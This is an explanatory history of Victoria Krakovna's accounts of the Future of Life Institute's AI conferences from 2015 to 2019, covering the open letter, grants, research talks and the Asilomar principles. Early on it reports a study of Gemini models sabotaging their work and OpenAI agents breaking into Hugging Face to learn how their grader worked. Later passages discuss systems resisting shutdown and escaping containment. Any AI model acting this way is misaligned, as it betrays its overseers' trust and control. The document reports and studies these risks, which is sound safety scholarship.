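# Victoria Krakovna's accounts of the Future of Life Institute's AI conferences, 2015 to 2019

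## Who Krakovna is and what she published about the conferences

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, held conferences on the long-term future of artificial intelligence in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, and in Puerto Rico again in January 2019. Researchers from universities and AI companies attended, along with economists, lawyers and philosophers. Victoria Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, helped organize all three. She works on AI safety, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to prevent serious harm from them.

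FLI was founded in 2014. The entry *Future of Life Institute* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists five founders: the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Krakovna, whose first name FLI often spelled Viktoriya. She was a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard around that time. In *Current Issues in AI Safety*, a panel discussion that the research organization FAR.AI published, she recalled reading about AI safety on the web forum LessWrong and deciding that it "seemed like a big deal". The panel is probably from 2024, since she called FLI ten years old.

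Early in 2016 she argued that people worried about AI safety should consider becoming AI researchers, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of *MIRI's February 2016 Newsletter* (2016). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an older nonprofit in the same field. By the Asilomar conference eleven months later she was a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI company, and she has stayed there. Longterm Wiki's *Victoria Krakovna* reproduces her list of papers from 2017 to 2025. The earlier papers are largely about side effects, which are changes an AI system makes to the world that its task does not require. Later ones test whether leading models have dangerous capabilities. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) put Google's Gemini models through 17 simulated deployments that gave them an incentive to sabotage their work, and found misbehaviour in about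 2 to 3% of the runs. Krakovna also posted on LessWrong that year about internal OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026 to find out how their evaluation grader worked.

### Why FLI held the conferences

The Future of Life Institute's official purpose for the first meeting, as stated in its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), was to identify research that could help "maximize the future benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls". Krakovna's own explanation, given on the FAR.AI panel some nine years later, is more about people. She said the conferences were meant to bring AI safety people together with machine learning researchers, who build systems that learn from data. The two groups were "very separate communities at that time", and it took a lot of work "just to get them to talk to each other".

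David Krueger, who spoke on the same panel and began graduate study in 2013, remembered the gap similarly. He said that machine learning researchers were "very hostile to the idea" when Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised it. Krueger had hoped that people in the field would give him good reasons to stop worrying about AI systems escaping human control. He recalled them saying instead that they had never thought about it and that it seemed silly. The Future of Life Institute likewise wrote that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the 2015 conference. These are all recollections by people who wanted the field to change, and FLI had an obvious interest in saying that the field had neglected safety. Still, Krueger was not an FLI founder, and his account is harsher than Krakovna's.

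Gronlund (2019) explained in *Beneficial AGI 2019* that FLI now wanted to look further ahead, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), because many groups and workshops were already dealing with present and near-future AI. AGI is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Superintelligence, which had its own session at Asilomar, is a system far more capable than people in nearly every mental task. FLI uses "beneficial AI", its label for the second conference, to mean AI that people develop so that it helps society and stays under human direction. Research on AGI safety had also grown enough by May 2018 for Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) to collect references in *AGI Safety Literature Review* for what they called an emerging field.

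Krakovna took on a larger role as the conferences grew. In 2015 she was one of seven local organizers, and the programme lists no talk by her. A separate scientific committee included Russell and the three founders of DeepMind, her future employer. At Asilomar she was again an organizer, gave one of the opening talks and sat on a panel about technical research. In 2019 she was an organizer, gave a talk, sat on a panel and chaired the technical safety sessions.

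### "Competence, not malice"

Krakovna gave her reasons for concern in a short slide deck, "AI risk: why and how?", which she presented as an FLI co-founder. The deck is undated, but it mentions the grants that FLI awarded to 37 teams in July 2015 and a second round that FLI was considering for 2017, so she must have made it between the first two conferences, in the second half of 2015 or in 2016.

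In *AI risk*, Krakovna wrote that the danger is "competence, not malice". A machine can do great harm without hating anyone if it is very good at pursuing an objective that leaves out something people care about. Her list of risks includes "setting omitted variables to extreme values", which can happen when an objective depends on only some of the things a system can affect. Keeping the others at ordinary levels does nothing for the objective, so a capable system will push one of them to its limit if that improves the objective even slightly. For example, if a factory controller's objective counts only output, nothing in it protects the river next door. Making the controller more capable makes this worse, because it finds more ways to raise output by harming the river.

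Krakovna also listed "problematic instrumental objectives", such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. These help with almost any goal, so a system might pursue them even though nobody asked it to. Another entry was an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system repeatedly improves its own design and its abilities grow faster than people can respond. She included shortcuts, where a system satisfies the literal wording of its task in an unintended way, and containment, the problem of keeping a system confined. Her entry on "human incentives" fits the slogan badly because it covers bad actors and the potential for an arms race, and so involves human malice.

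The case for acting early was roughly as follows. Progress in AI had sped up over the previous ten years, and many experts expected human-level AI within the century. It was "not imminent, but would be a big deal!" At best it might solve disease and poverty, and at worst it posed an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future. When outcomes vary that much, even a small improvement in the odds is valuable, and Krakovna held that research could start improving them now. Much of the argument depends on that last claim. Someone could accept the rest and still doubt that safety research will apply to machines whose design nobody yet knows. The deck is a set of bullet points for a talk, and the only response to this doubt in it is the research programme itself.

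That programme, which follows FLI's open letter of 2015 in the deck, has four parts, three of which she phrased as an engineer's questions:

- Verification: "did I build the system right?" Does it meet its specification?
- Validity: "did I build the right system?" Is the specification what people wanted in the first place?
- Security: how can one prevent manipulation, from outside the system or from inside it?
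- Control: "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" Can people interrupt the system, and will it accept correction?

She placed value learning under validity. Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want from their behaviour, feedback or judgments. It responds directly to the omitted-variable problem, since nobody can write down everything that matters, even about a river. The first two questions are familiar from software engineering, where programmers have long distinguished between building a product correctly and choosing the right one to build. This was a sensible place to begin for someone trying to interest machine learning researchers in a subject that many of them thought silly.

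Krakovna later made an argument with the same structure but more urgency. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, given while she was at Google DeepMind, she put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 15 years at around 10%. Her central worry was misaligned power-seeking, which is closely related to the "instrumental objectives" in the old slides. She said her view rested about 60% on conceptual arguments and 40% on empirical examples, whereas the early slides had contained only arguments.

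### What she wrote about the meetings themselves

Krakovna's known accounts of the conferences are slides. The 2017 slides summarize the research workshop held before the main Asilomar conference, and the 2019 slides are from her own talk on measuring side effects. For 2015, the closest is the "AI risk" deck, which covers the open letter and the grants that followed but nothing anyone said in San Juan.

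The 2017 deck, *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* (Krakovna, 2017), is the only one of the three that reports on other people's contributions. It almost certainly accompanied the talk she gave on the morning of January 6, the day after the workshop ended. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) includes slides and a video for that talk, and a video of the panel Krakovna joined the next day. In 2019, Krueger (2019) summarized the technical workshop for the main conference instead, with Krakovna's side-effects talk as one of seven items. Krakovna did not sign FLI's own reports on the meetings. Jesse Galef wrote the short notice of January 2015, Ariel Conn the 2017 page and Kirsten Gronlund the 2019 page.

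Krakovna did write about other events. *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016) is her first-person report on a large machine learning conference in Barcelona, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published nine days before she spoke at Asilomar. No similar report followed Asilomar. FLI's archive of her posts has no entries between the Barcelona report and May 1, 2017, or between January 2018 and June 2019. On LessWrong, she posted in March 2019 about designing agents to avoid side effects, the subject of her conference talk two months earlier, but published no report on the conference itself. She may well have written about the first conference, in January 2015, on her personal blog.

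### The confidentiality rules

One likely reason for the gap is that FLI asked everyone at these meetings to be discreet. Under the ordinary Chatham House Rule, participants may use what people say at a meeting but may not reveal who said it. FLI invoked the rule in 2015 and kept the press out, but it worded the rule as "nobody's talks or statements will be shared without their permission". Taken literally, this is stricter than the original, because a guest would need a researcher's permission even to write, without naming anyone, that one researcher expected human-level AI within decades. It is also looser in one way, because speakers who agreed could be named. Many did agree, and Galef (2015), in *AI Conference*, noted six days after the meeting closed that most speakers had posted their talks.

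For 2017 and 2019 FLI used what it called the FrieNDA, a pun on "friend" and "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). Conn and Gronlund both described only its effect, which was that FLI posted videos and slides only if the speaker approved. Conn expected to post almost everything from the main conference. Gronlund noted that there were no videos from the 2019 workshop, so Krakovna's side-effects talk survives only as slides.

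Participants could still describe the general mood under the rules, and MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) did so for San Juan and named many of the people there. But the rules tilted the public record towards prepared talks and away from argument. In 2015 FLI set aside more than two hours on each of two afternoons for free time and small-group discussion on the beach, followed by fifteen minutes for the groups to report back. If a sceptic or a convert changed their mind in one of those groups, the public record does not show it. The need for permission probably skews the record further, since a speaker who had said something awkward about an employer could decline to have it posted.

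Krakovna was also reporting on her own institute's event. Her 2017 deck covers work that FLI had paid for, and she presented it as a host would, calling the grant recipients "awesome people" and closing by inviting the audience to chat with them. She is a good source on who worked on which problem, because she knew the programme from the inside and many of the speakers' own slides are online for comparison. Her deck is weak evidence of how good the work was, or whether the doubters in the room found it convincing. She had reason to be encouraging and no reason to dwell on failures, and an opening talk at a conference is a poor place for criticism.

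Krakovna signed FLI's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but later wrote that, looking back, the letter "seems a bit premature". She would now prefer a conditional pause in the future, when there is more solid evidence of misalignment and the time could be put to better use.

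## Puerto Rico 2015: agreement that safety research was worth doing

FLI held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan from January 2 to 5, 2015, with funding from Jaan Tallinn. About 80 invited guests came, according to FLI's review of its year, *2015* (Conn, 2015). Krakovna's biography in the participant list (Future of Life Institute, *The Future of AI*) mentions her work on Bayesian statistics and her silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but no research on AI safety.

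The first morning had one review talk on each of four themes: law, economics, how and when people might create human-level AI, and the long-term future. Each theme then had a three-hour session of short talks and a panel. The economists discussed how to gain from AI without wrecking the labour market. The lawyers discussed liability, starting from the thought that if self-driving cars halved America's 32,000 annual road deaths, their makers would get 16,000 lawsuits and no thanks for the lives saved. The organizers asked speakers in the session on human-level AI to leave ethics and consequences for the afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", where Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke. It was the only one of the four sessions about machines far beyond human ability.

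The Future of Life Institute has posted slides or text for 13 of the 17 talks. The missing four include those by Musk and Demis Hassabis, head of DeepMind. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards), covered the routes to human-level AI. His outline in *Creating Human-level AI* gives "Sharing power" as the "hard problem".

Tallinn posted a full script, in which he borrowed an example from Stuart Russell about a self-driving car whose only goal is to arrive as quickly as possible. The passengers arrive "covered in vomit and chased by police helicopters". Adding a speed limit barely helps, because the car can still accelerate and brake violently. This is the omitted-variable problem from Krakovna's "AI risk" slides. Tallinn also told safety researchers to write code and build formal models, so that nobody would mistake their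 work for "post-modernist babbling", and he asked AI researchers to retire about a dozen objections that their colleagues kept repeating.

### The open letter

Within days of the meeting, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. Its signers agreed that "there are concrete research directions that can be pursued today". They asked nothing of governments and did not ask companies to slow down. The only word in the letter for what might go wrong is "pitfalls". Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who signed, admitted in *Artificial intelligence* (2015) that the request might look odd: "Who in their right mind would not want AI to be beneficial?" The signers' reason for the request was that AI researchers had until then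 worked largely on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose".

The number of signatures grew quickly. On January 11 there were just over 70, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, a center Tallinn co-founded. An early press report, CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, put the number above 1,000. Meia Chita-Tegmark reported more than 6,000 in Huffington Post's *Future of AI at SciFoo 2015*, her article about a workshop that June. *AI Magazine* printed the letter that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and gave the total as nearly 7,000. The total had passed 8,000 by February 2016, and FLI's counter now stands at 11,251.

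The later totals are weak evidence of support among AI researchers, since the magazine's editor found filmmakers, students and physicists among the signers. The early names are better evidence. They include Krakovna, as well as Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three leaders of deep learning, the approach based on many-layered neural networks that was driving the field's progress. None of those three is in the conference's group photograph, so the letter had support beyond the people who attended.

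### One robot, four problems

The letter came with a longer research agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) wrote with input from the guests. Krakovna later took the four headings and the engineer's questions in her slides from this agenda. Russell and colleagues illustrated validity with a robot vacuum cleaner, and the same example can also illustrate the other three headings.

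**Verification** calls for a proof, which for the robot would have the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For example, φ could be that the floor is flat and dry, and ψ that the robot picks up as much dirt as possible. Programmers have produced such proofs for conventional software, including a complete operating-system kernel called seL4. A robot is harder to verify because it works in homes its designers have never seen, and harder still if it learns. Learning theory offers probabilistic guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the maker could be 95% confident that the robot's dirt detector misjudges no more than 1% of floor patches. But this guarantee holds only if the customers' floors resemble a random draw from the same source as the training floors, and Russell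 and colleagues noted that a meaningful guarantee can require a prohibitive number of examples.

**Validity** is about what can go wrong even when the proof is correct. φ may be false, for instance because the house has a staircase, or ψ may be a bad requirement. If a robot has to pick up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and collect it again. The agenda's remedy is to define the task by how clean the floor is. Even then, the robot might keep the floor clean by shutting the dog outside. No proof can rule out errors like these, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

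**Security** would mean, for instance, stopping a burglar from taking over the robot to map the house. Russell and colleagues also suggested research on "containers" for much more capable systems, in case the attack comes from the system itself.

**Control** of today's robots takes only a stop button. That may not be enough for a cleaning robot that can plan ahead, because staying on lets it collect more dirt. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it does not resist shutdown or changes to its goals. Russell and colleagues thought that work on designing such systems "appears tractable and useful".

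The agenda has separate short-term and long-term parts. The short-term part also covers forecasting which jobs AI will automate, deciding who pays when an autonomous car crashes, and defining autonomy precisely enough to ban a weapon. An economist or a lawyer could support all of this work without any view on superintelligence. For the long-term part, Russell and colleagues argued that the chance of building human-level AI "need not be high, merely non-negligible" to justify research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The insurance argument supports the modest spending they asked for, but it would not justify large spending without some estimate of how likely human-level AI is.

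### Musk's $10 million

Musk promised $10 million at the end of the conference, and FLI announced the donation on January 15. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and reports that he agreed with them. Most of the money was for technical AI research, and the rest was for related work in economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015).

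In FLI's announcement that month, Krakovna said that anybody could send in a proposal and that "the best ideas will win" whether they came from academia, industry or elsewhere. Consumerist's *Elon Musk Donates $10M To Help Save Humankind From The Robots* (2015) quoted her. Applications opened on January 22.

FLI planned to spend about $6 million of the gift in this first round. Musk's terms spread that evenly over three years, at $2 million a year, so funding one-year projects would leave some of the second and third years' money unspent. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, partly to get around this and partly because its staff thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. On July 1 FLI announced grants of about $7 million, about a sixth of it from Open Philanthropy, to 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants.

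The largest reported award was $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy, led by Bostrom. MIRI received $300,000 directly. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control" received $136,000. Three projects were on how AI could learn people's values from their behaviour. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) reports that FLI gave another $2 million of Musk's money to ten AGI projects in 2018.

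The competition was less open than Krakovna's statement suggests. FLI capped overhead, the part of a grant that a university keeps for running costs, at 15%, and told finalists that requests under $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy found that some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and suspected that small budgets were part of the reason. Deep learning ended up "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. Open Philanthropy's staff also found far fewer very strong first-round proposals than FLI's summary of the reviews had led them to expect. They were still very happy with the result and let FLI's staff review the write-up before publishing it, so the criticisms are probably fair.

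### How much did they agree on?

By the end of the conference, Conn wrote, "essentially everyone had signed" the letter. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, gave a similar account in MIRI's review of the year. He had flown in expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines are a serious risk, but found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". Soares published this the day before MIRI opened its summer fundraiser, in a post that told donors their support had helped bring the moment about. He was there and may well have described the mood accurately, but "many challenges lie ahead" is a much weaker claim than the one he had come to defend.

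The letter is also weaker, because a signer could think human-level AI was 20 years away or 300, and could put the chance of catastrophe at 50% or near zero. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's director, attended and signed. He wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that most experts thought human-level AI was at least decades away, "and possibly even centuries". The agreement was not entirely new. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research on keeping complex systems predictable. Selman and Eric Horvitz chaired that panel, and both were on the scientific committee for the San Juan conference.

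Soares wrote that the consensus led to the letter, but many guests may have signed it before the conference began. Tallinn thanked the guests in his script for having already signed, and he probably wrote the script before New Year, because he described an essay from July 2014 as published "earlier this year". If so, those signatures are not evidence that the discussions changed the guests' minds.

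FLI did not make the conference public until it was over. The robotics site Robohub (2015) called it "closed (some would say 'secretive')" and blamed the secrecy for "a flurry of hyped headlines from a jilted media" that had been left to guess. FLI wanted "candid and constructive discussions", which is a fair reason when company researchers are talking about their own products, and most of the slides came out soon afterwards. The choice of guests matters more than the secrecy for any claim of consensus. The group photograph shows 13 people from CSER, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, all of which already studied such risks. Together with FLI's seven local organizers, they made up about a quarter of the attendees.

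Krakovna described the agreement modestly. In May 2015 she summarized a survey of researchers' opinions by the blogger Scott Alexander, who had found that sceptics and worriers both wanted a few bright people working on the problem and that neither group wanted panic or a ban. She concluded in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) that AI researchers dislike hype and approve of studying the possible risks. Her conclusion is close to what the letter says, and the evidence supports it.

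### Krakovna's view of the field in December 2015

Eleven months after the San Juan conference, Krakovna went to the NIPS machine learning conference in Montreal. Attendance had almost doubled in a year to nearly 4,000. In *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015), she wrote of "a visceral sense of how quickly the field of machine learning is progressing". She had helped organize a symposium at the conference, "Algorithms Among Us", with panels on AI's near-term effects, when general AI might arrive, and research priorities.

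Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu was known for comparing worry about general AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. In Montreal he made the same comparison with Alpha Centauri instead. He argued that even the best forecasters cannot see five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Murray Shanahan, one of the symposium's organizers, replied that someone who knows nothing about the world beyond five years cannot rule out general AI in 20. Yet Ng also endorsed long-term safety research. Krakovna reported that it did not appeal to him personally, but he thought somebody should be doing it.

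Shane Legg of DeepMind said AI safety was both overblown and underemphasized, because the media made the danger sound imminent while too few people were working on the actual problems. He wanted research on containment, systems that people can interrupt, and ways to keep a system's goals stable. LeCun compared developing general AI to crossing mountains in fog, with some peaks visible and an unknown number hidden.

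The panellists also disagreed about interpretability, or how well people can understand why a system produces its outputs. Krakovna was researching this topic by then. LeCun thought its main benefit was robustness, which he expected to come anyway from better methods for applying what a system has learned to new tasks. Percy Liang replied that researchers owe the rest of the world an explanation of what their systems are doing. Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft wanted a clearer definition of the word before anyone drew conclusions, and Krakovna agreed that the definition needed work.

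OpenAI launched the same week, as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, a hundred times Musk's gift to FLI. Musk was one of its backers, and Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, had also been in San Juan. Krakovna thought its plan to publish openly was clearly good in the short and medium term, but she was uneasy about what would happen as the research got closer to general AI.

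## Asilomar 2017: her research summary and the 23 principles

FLI's second conference consisted of two events at the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California. On January 4 and 5, 2017, researchers with FLI grants presented their progress at a workshop. The main conference, Beneficial AI 2017, ran for two and a half days, starting on the morning of January 6. Conn listed about 160 attendees, twice as many as in San Juan, including Daniel Kahneman, Larry Page and Sam Altman.

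Krakovna summarized the workshop for this larger audience on the opening morning, between talks by Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Her slides cover four research areas, each with one question and a sentence or two on each researcher's answer. She mentioned 16 of the 25 people who gave grant talks. She left out the workshop's panels, including one on how fast a self-improving AI system would gain ability and a "red-team" panel on what could go wrong with AGI. The audience therefore heard little about the arguments between researchers.

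### Value learning

Krakovna asked how people can specify "complicated human values and ethics" to AI systems. Three of the answers relied on human feedback. She summarized Russell's answer as teaching the system by demonstrating human actions, using cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person acts more or less optimally and infers a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) that would explain their behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016), identifies two flaws in using this method to align a robot with human values. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could end up trying to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize the person's reward. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that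 making coffee efficiently is a bad way to teach someone to make it, because the robot never sees where the spare supplies are or what to do if the pot is left on the hot plate.

Their alternative is a game in which the person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with probabilities over the possible functions and updates them as it watches the person. Because they share a reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot to learn.

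In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, in any mix, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, the person prefers paperclips very slightly. Someone acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that treats this as expert behaviour learns only that θ is above 0.5. If it began by treating all values of θ as equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 on their own items to gain 3.2 from the robot's.

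Uncertainty about the reward may also help with shutdown. The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended the main conference, explained in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) that a system that is uncertain about human values would not naturally resist being switched off, since the person at the switch might understand them better. The technical people he met thought such a system was possible but would require rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up. The safeguard also weakens as the system grows more confident, and it could fail if the system is confidently wrong.

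Owain Evans of Oxford was more worried about the people giving the demonstrations. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) starts from the usual model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(αU). U is the option's expected utility, and α measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Someone picks a doughnut over a salad 9 times in 10. With α set to 1, the odds of 9 to 1 equal e raised to the difference in utility, so the learner infers a preference of ln 9, about 2.2, for the doughnut. But if temptation adds 3 to the doughnut's pull at the moment of choice without making it more valuable to the person, the true preference is 2.2 − 3, or about −0.8, and the person prefers the salad. More observations of the same kind would only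 narrow the learner's estimate around the wrong value.

It is hard to tell whether temptation adds 3 or 0, because both explanations predict the same choices at the same counter. Evans and colleagues addressed this by comparing behaviour in different settings. One of their simulated agents sets off for a vegetarian café but gives in when it passes a doughnut shop, while another takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Neither route makes much sense for an agent that simply likes doughnuts best. In a test where an agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once, their model gave a 0.59 probability that it really preferred the café. That is only slightly better than chance, though it is based on just three choices. A model without temptation led to the opposite conclusion.

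In *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, Evans (2017) told the workshop that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can be "arbitrarily" wrong about biased people, even in simple problems. He said a modified version can recover their true preferences. That version has to include the right biases, though, and nobody has a complete list of them. Much of his talk covered a method Krakovna left out, in which a person watches a system learn and blocks any catastrophic action until a second program has learned to do the blocking.

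Researchers have since relaxed the assumption that people act optimally, but the problem remains. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exponentially reduced the computation needed to solve the cooperative game and allowed for people who are not fully rational. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, still called the assumption of near-optimality "a big limitation" when the person is learning too. They proved guarantees for some such cases and showed that no guarantee is possible in others. Russell co-authored both papers.

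Paul Christiano of OpenAI was concerned with the effort of giving feedback. He proposed semi-supervised learning, in which a system learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Evans discussed a version of the same problem, in which a system incurs a fixed penalty each time it asks a person to score an action, so it must work out which questions are worth asking.

The other three researchers wanted to build morality into AI systems. Francesca Rossi of IBM proposed to specify ethical laws as constraints, which would limit what a system may do however much its users want the result. Rossi (2017) listed a project paper on embedding ethical principles in systems that help groups make decisions. Vincent Conitzer of Duke wanted to find patterns in people's ethical decisions and build those into AI systems. Adrian Weller of Cambridge asked whether people can make their moral concepts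 more precise and consistent. With Conitzer's approach, nobody has to write down all the rules, but the decisions the system learns from may contain the same inconsistencies that bothered Evans. Weller's question also matters for Rossi's approach, since a system cannot obey two contradictory constraints.

### Self-modification, unfamiliar situations and governance

Krakovna's next question was how AI systems can modify themselves and stay safe. Ramana Kumar was using formal verification to study self-referential reasoning. A system that has to prove its successor safe must be able to rely on the successor's proofs. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system containing ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so proving the safety of a successor that reasons the same way is difficult. Bas Steunebrink proposed making small modifications and testing each one. This is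 much easier, but a test covers only the situations someone thought to try, and many small changes can add up to a large one.

Under anomaly detection, Krakovna asked how a system can recognize that it is in an unfamiliar setting and generalize from past experience. The problem had come up in the 2015 research agenda, where guarantees for a learning system held only if new cases resembled the training data. If a robot vacuum cleaner that learned on wood and tile meets a thick carpet, the four researchers' answers lead to different designs:

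- Tom Dietterich would run a monitoring program that detects when the robot's original program is extrapolating.
- Fuxin Li would never extrapolate. His system tests whether an input is normal or adversarial, meaning that someone designed it to fool the system.
- Brian Ziebart would be pessimistic and plan for the worst case that still fits the earlier observations.
- Percy Liang argued that good predictions are possible without assuming where the new data come from.

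Dietterich's and Li's methods depend on the robot noticing the carpet. A robot that stops at every unfamiliar floor is safe but may not clean much. Ziebart's method lets the robot carry on, but makes it too cautious on floors that turn out to be harmless.

The last area was governance, or how to help policymakers manage AI's effects on society. Heather Roff was defining "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons at the tactical, operational and strategic levels, which are roughly the single attack, the campaign and the war. Peter Asaro asked who is responsible for what such weapons do, and wanted definitions of autonomy, agency and liability. Moshe Vardi was organizing a summit on job automation. Nick Bostrom was working out what good policy would need to achieve during a transition to machine intelligence, under the headings of efficiency, coordination and the common good.

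### How FLI and its guests wrote the principles

Krakovna did not mention the Asilomar AI Principles, the conference's best-known result, in her slides. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how FLI produced them. FLI staff collected views from existing reports on AI, condensed them into a list, surveyed the guests before the conference and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, added several principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed all the guests on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

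Alexander considered most of the draft principles "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch a room full of geniuses debate them. A Harvard philosophy professor ran Alexander's table so well that the group reached an answer that seemed obviously correct in hindsight. Alexander's girlfriend told him that other tables "did everything short of come to blows". The voting rule may explain both the platitudes and the quarrels. If everyone voted, fewer than 20 people could keep a principle off the list, so a specific commitment that one faction disliked had little chance.

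The final list has five principles on research issues, 13 on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) gives the full text, including these four:

- **AI Arms Race (18):** "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided."
- **Capability Caution (19):** since there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".
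- **Recursive Self-Improvement (22):** systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".
- **Common Good (23):** people should develop superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and it should benefit everyone, not a single state or organization.

Principle 18 is only about weapons. Toby Walsh, an AI professor who signed, worried that militaries would field "stupid AI" unable to tell soldiers from civilians. Under principle 5, which covers racing between AI developers, teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Alexander said this is hard because two teams equally close to superintelligence will probably both skip the safety tests if the winner gains a huge advantage. The guests, mostly American and European, realized they had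 few contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia.

Principle 19 reached 90% support even though attendees disagreed about what it implied. Dan Weld of the University of Washington accepted the wording but said it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job loss and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville defended the principle by comparing AI to cryptography, where researchers plan for the worst case, and said people should assume that AI "will become maximally capable". That is itself a strong assumption about capabilities, although a reasonable one to plan around.

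Read literally, Principle 22 covers AI systems designed to improve themselves, but not those that acquire the ability by accident. Principle 23 sets conditions on developing superintelligence but does not oppose it. In October 2025, however, FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 106,000 people have signed that statement.

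The Asilomar principles have 5,720 signatures. An older count on the same page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that its staff had signed, and highlighted the principles' cautions about arms races, value misalignment, self-improvement and superintelligence. Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reports that California's legislature unanimously endorsed the principles on August 30, 2018. A 2023 California resolution on the bill-tracking site LegiScan reproduced them, but neither measure made them binding on companies.

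### Objections and replies

Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had been a guest in San Juan but was not invited to Asilomar, refused to sign the principles. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), he argued that they were ambiguous where people's interests conflict. Principles 14 and 15 call for sharing AI's benefits, but a society could claim to do that by paying subsistence welfare to people who lose their jobs while the owners of AI systems become enormously rich. Principles 7 and 8 require explanations only when a system causes harm or helps to decide a court case. Hibbard wanted developers to disclose what every advanced system is for and how it works, so that the public would not have to trust "technology elites" to settle such ambiguities fairly.

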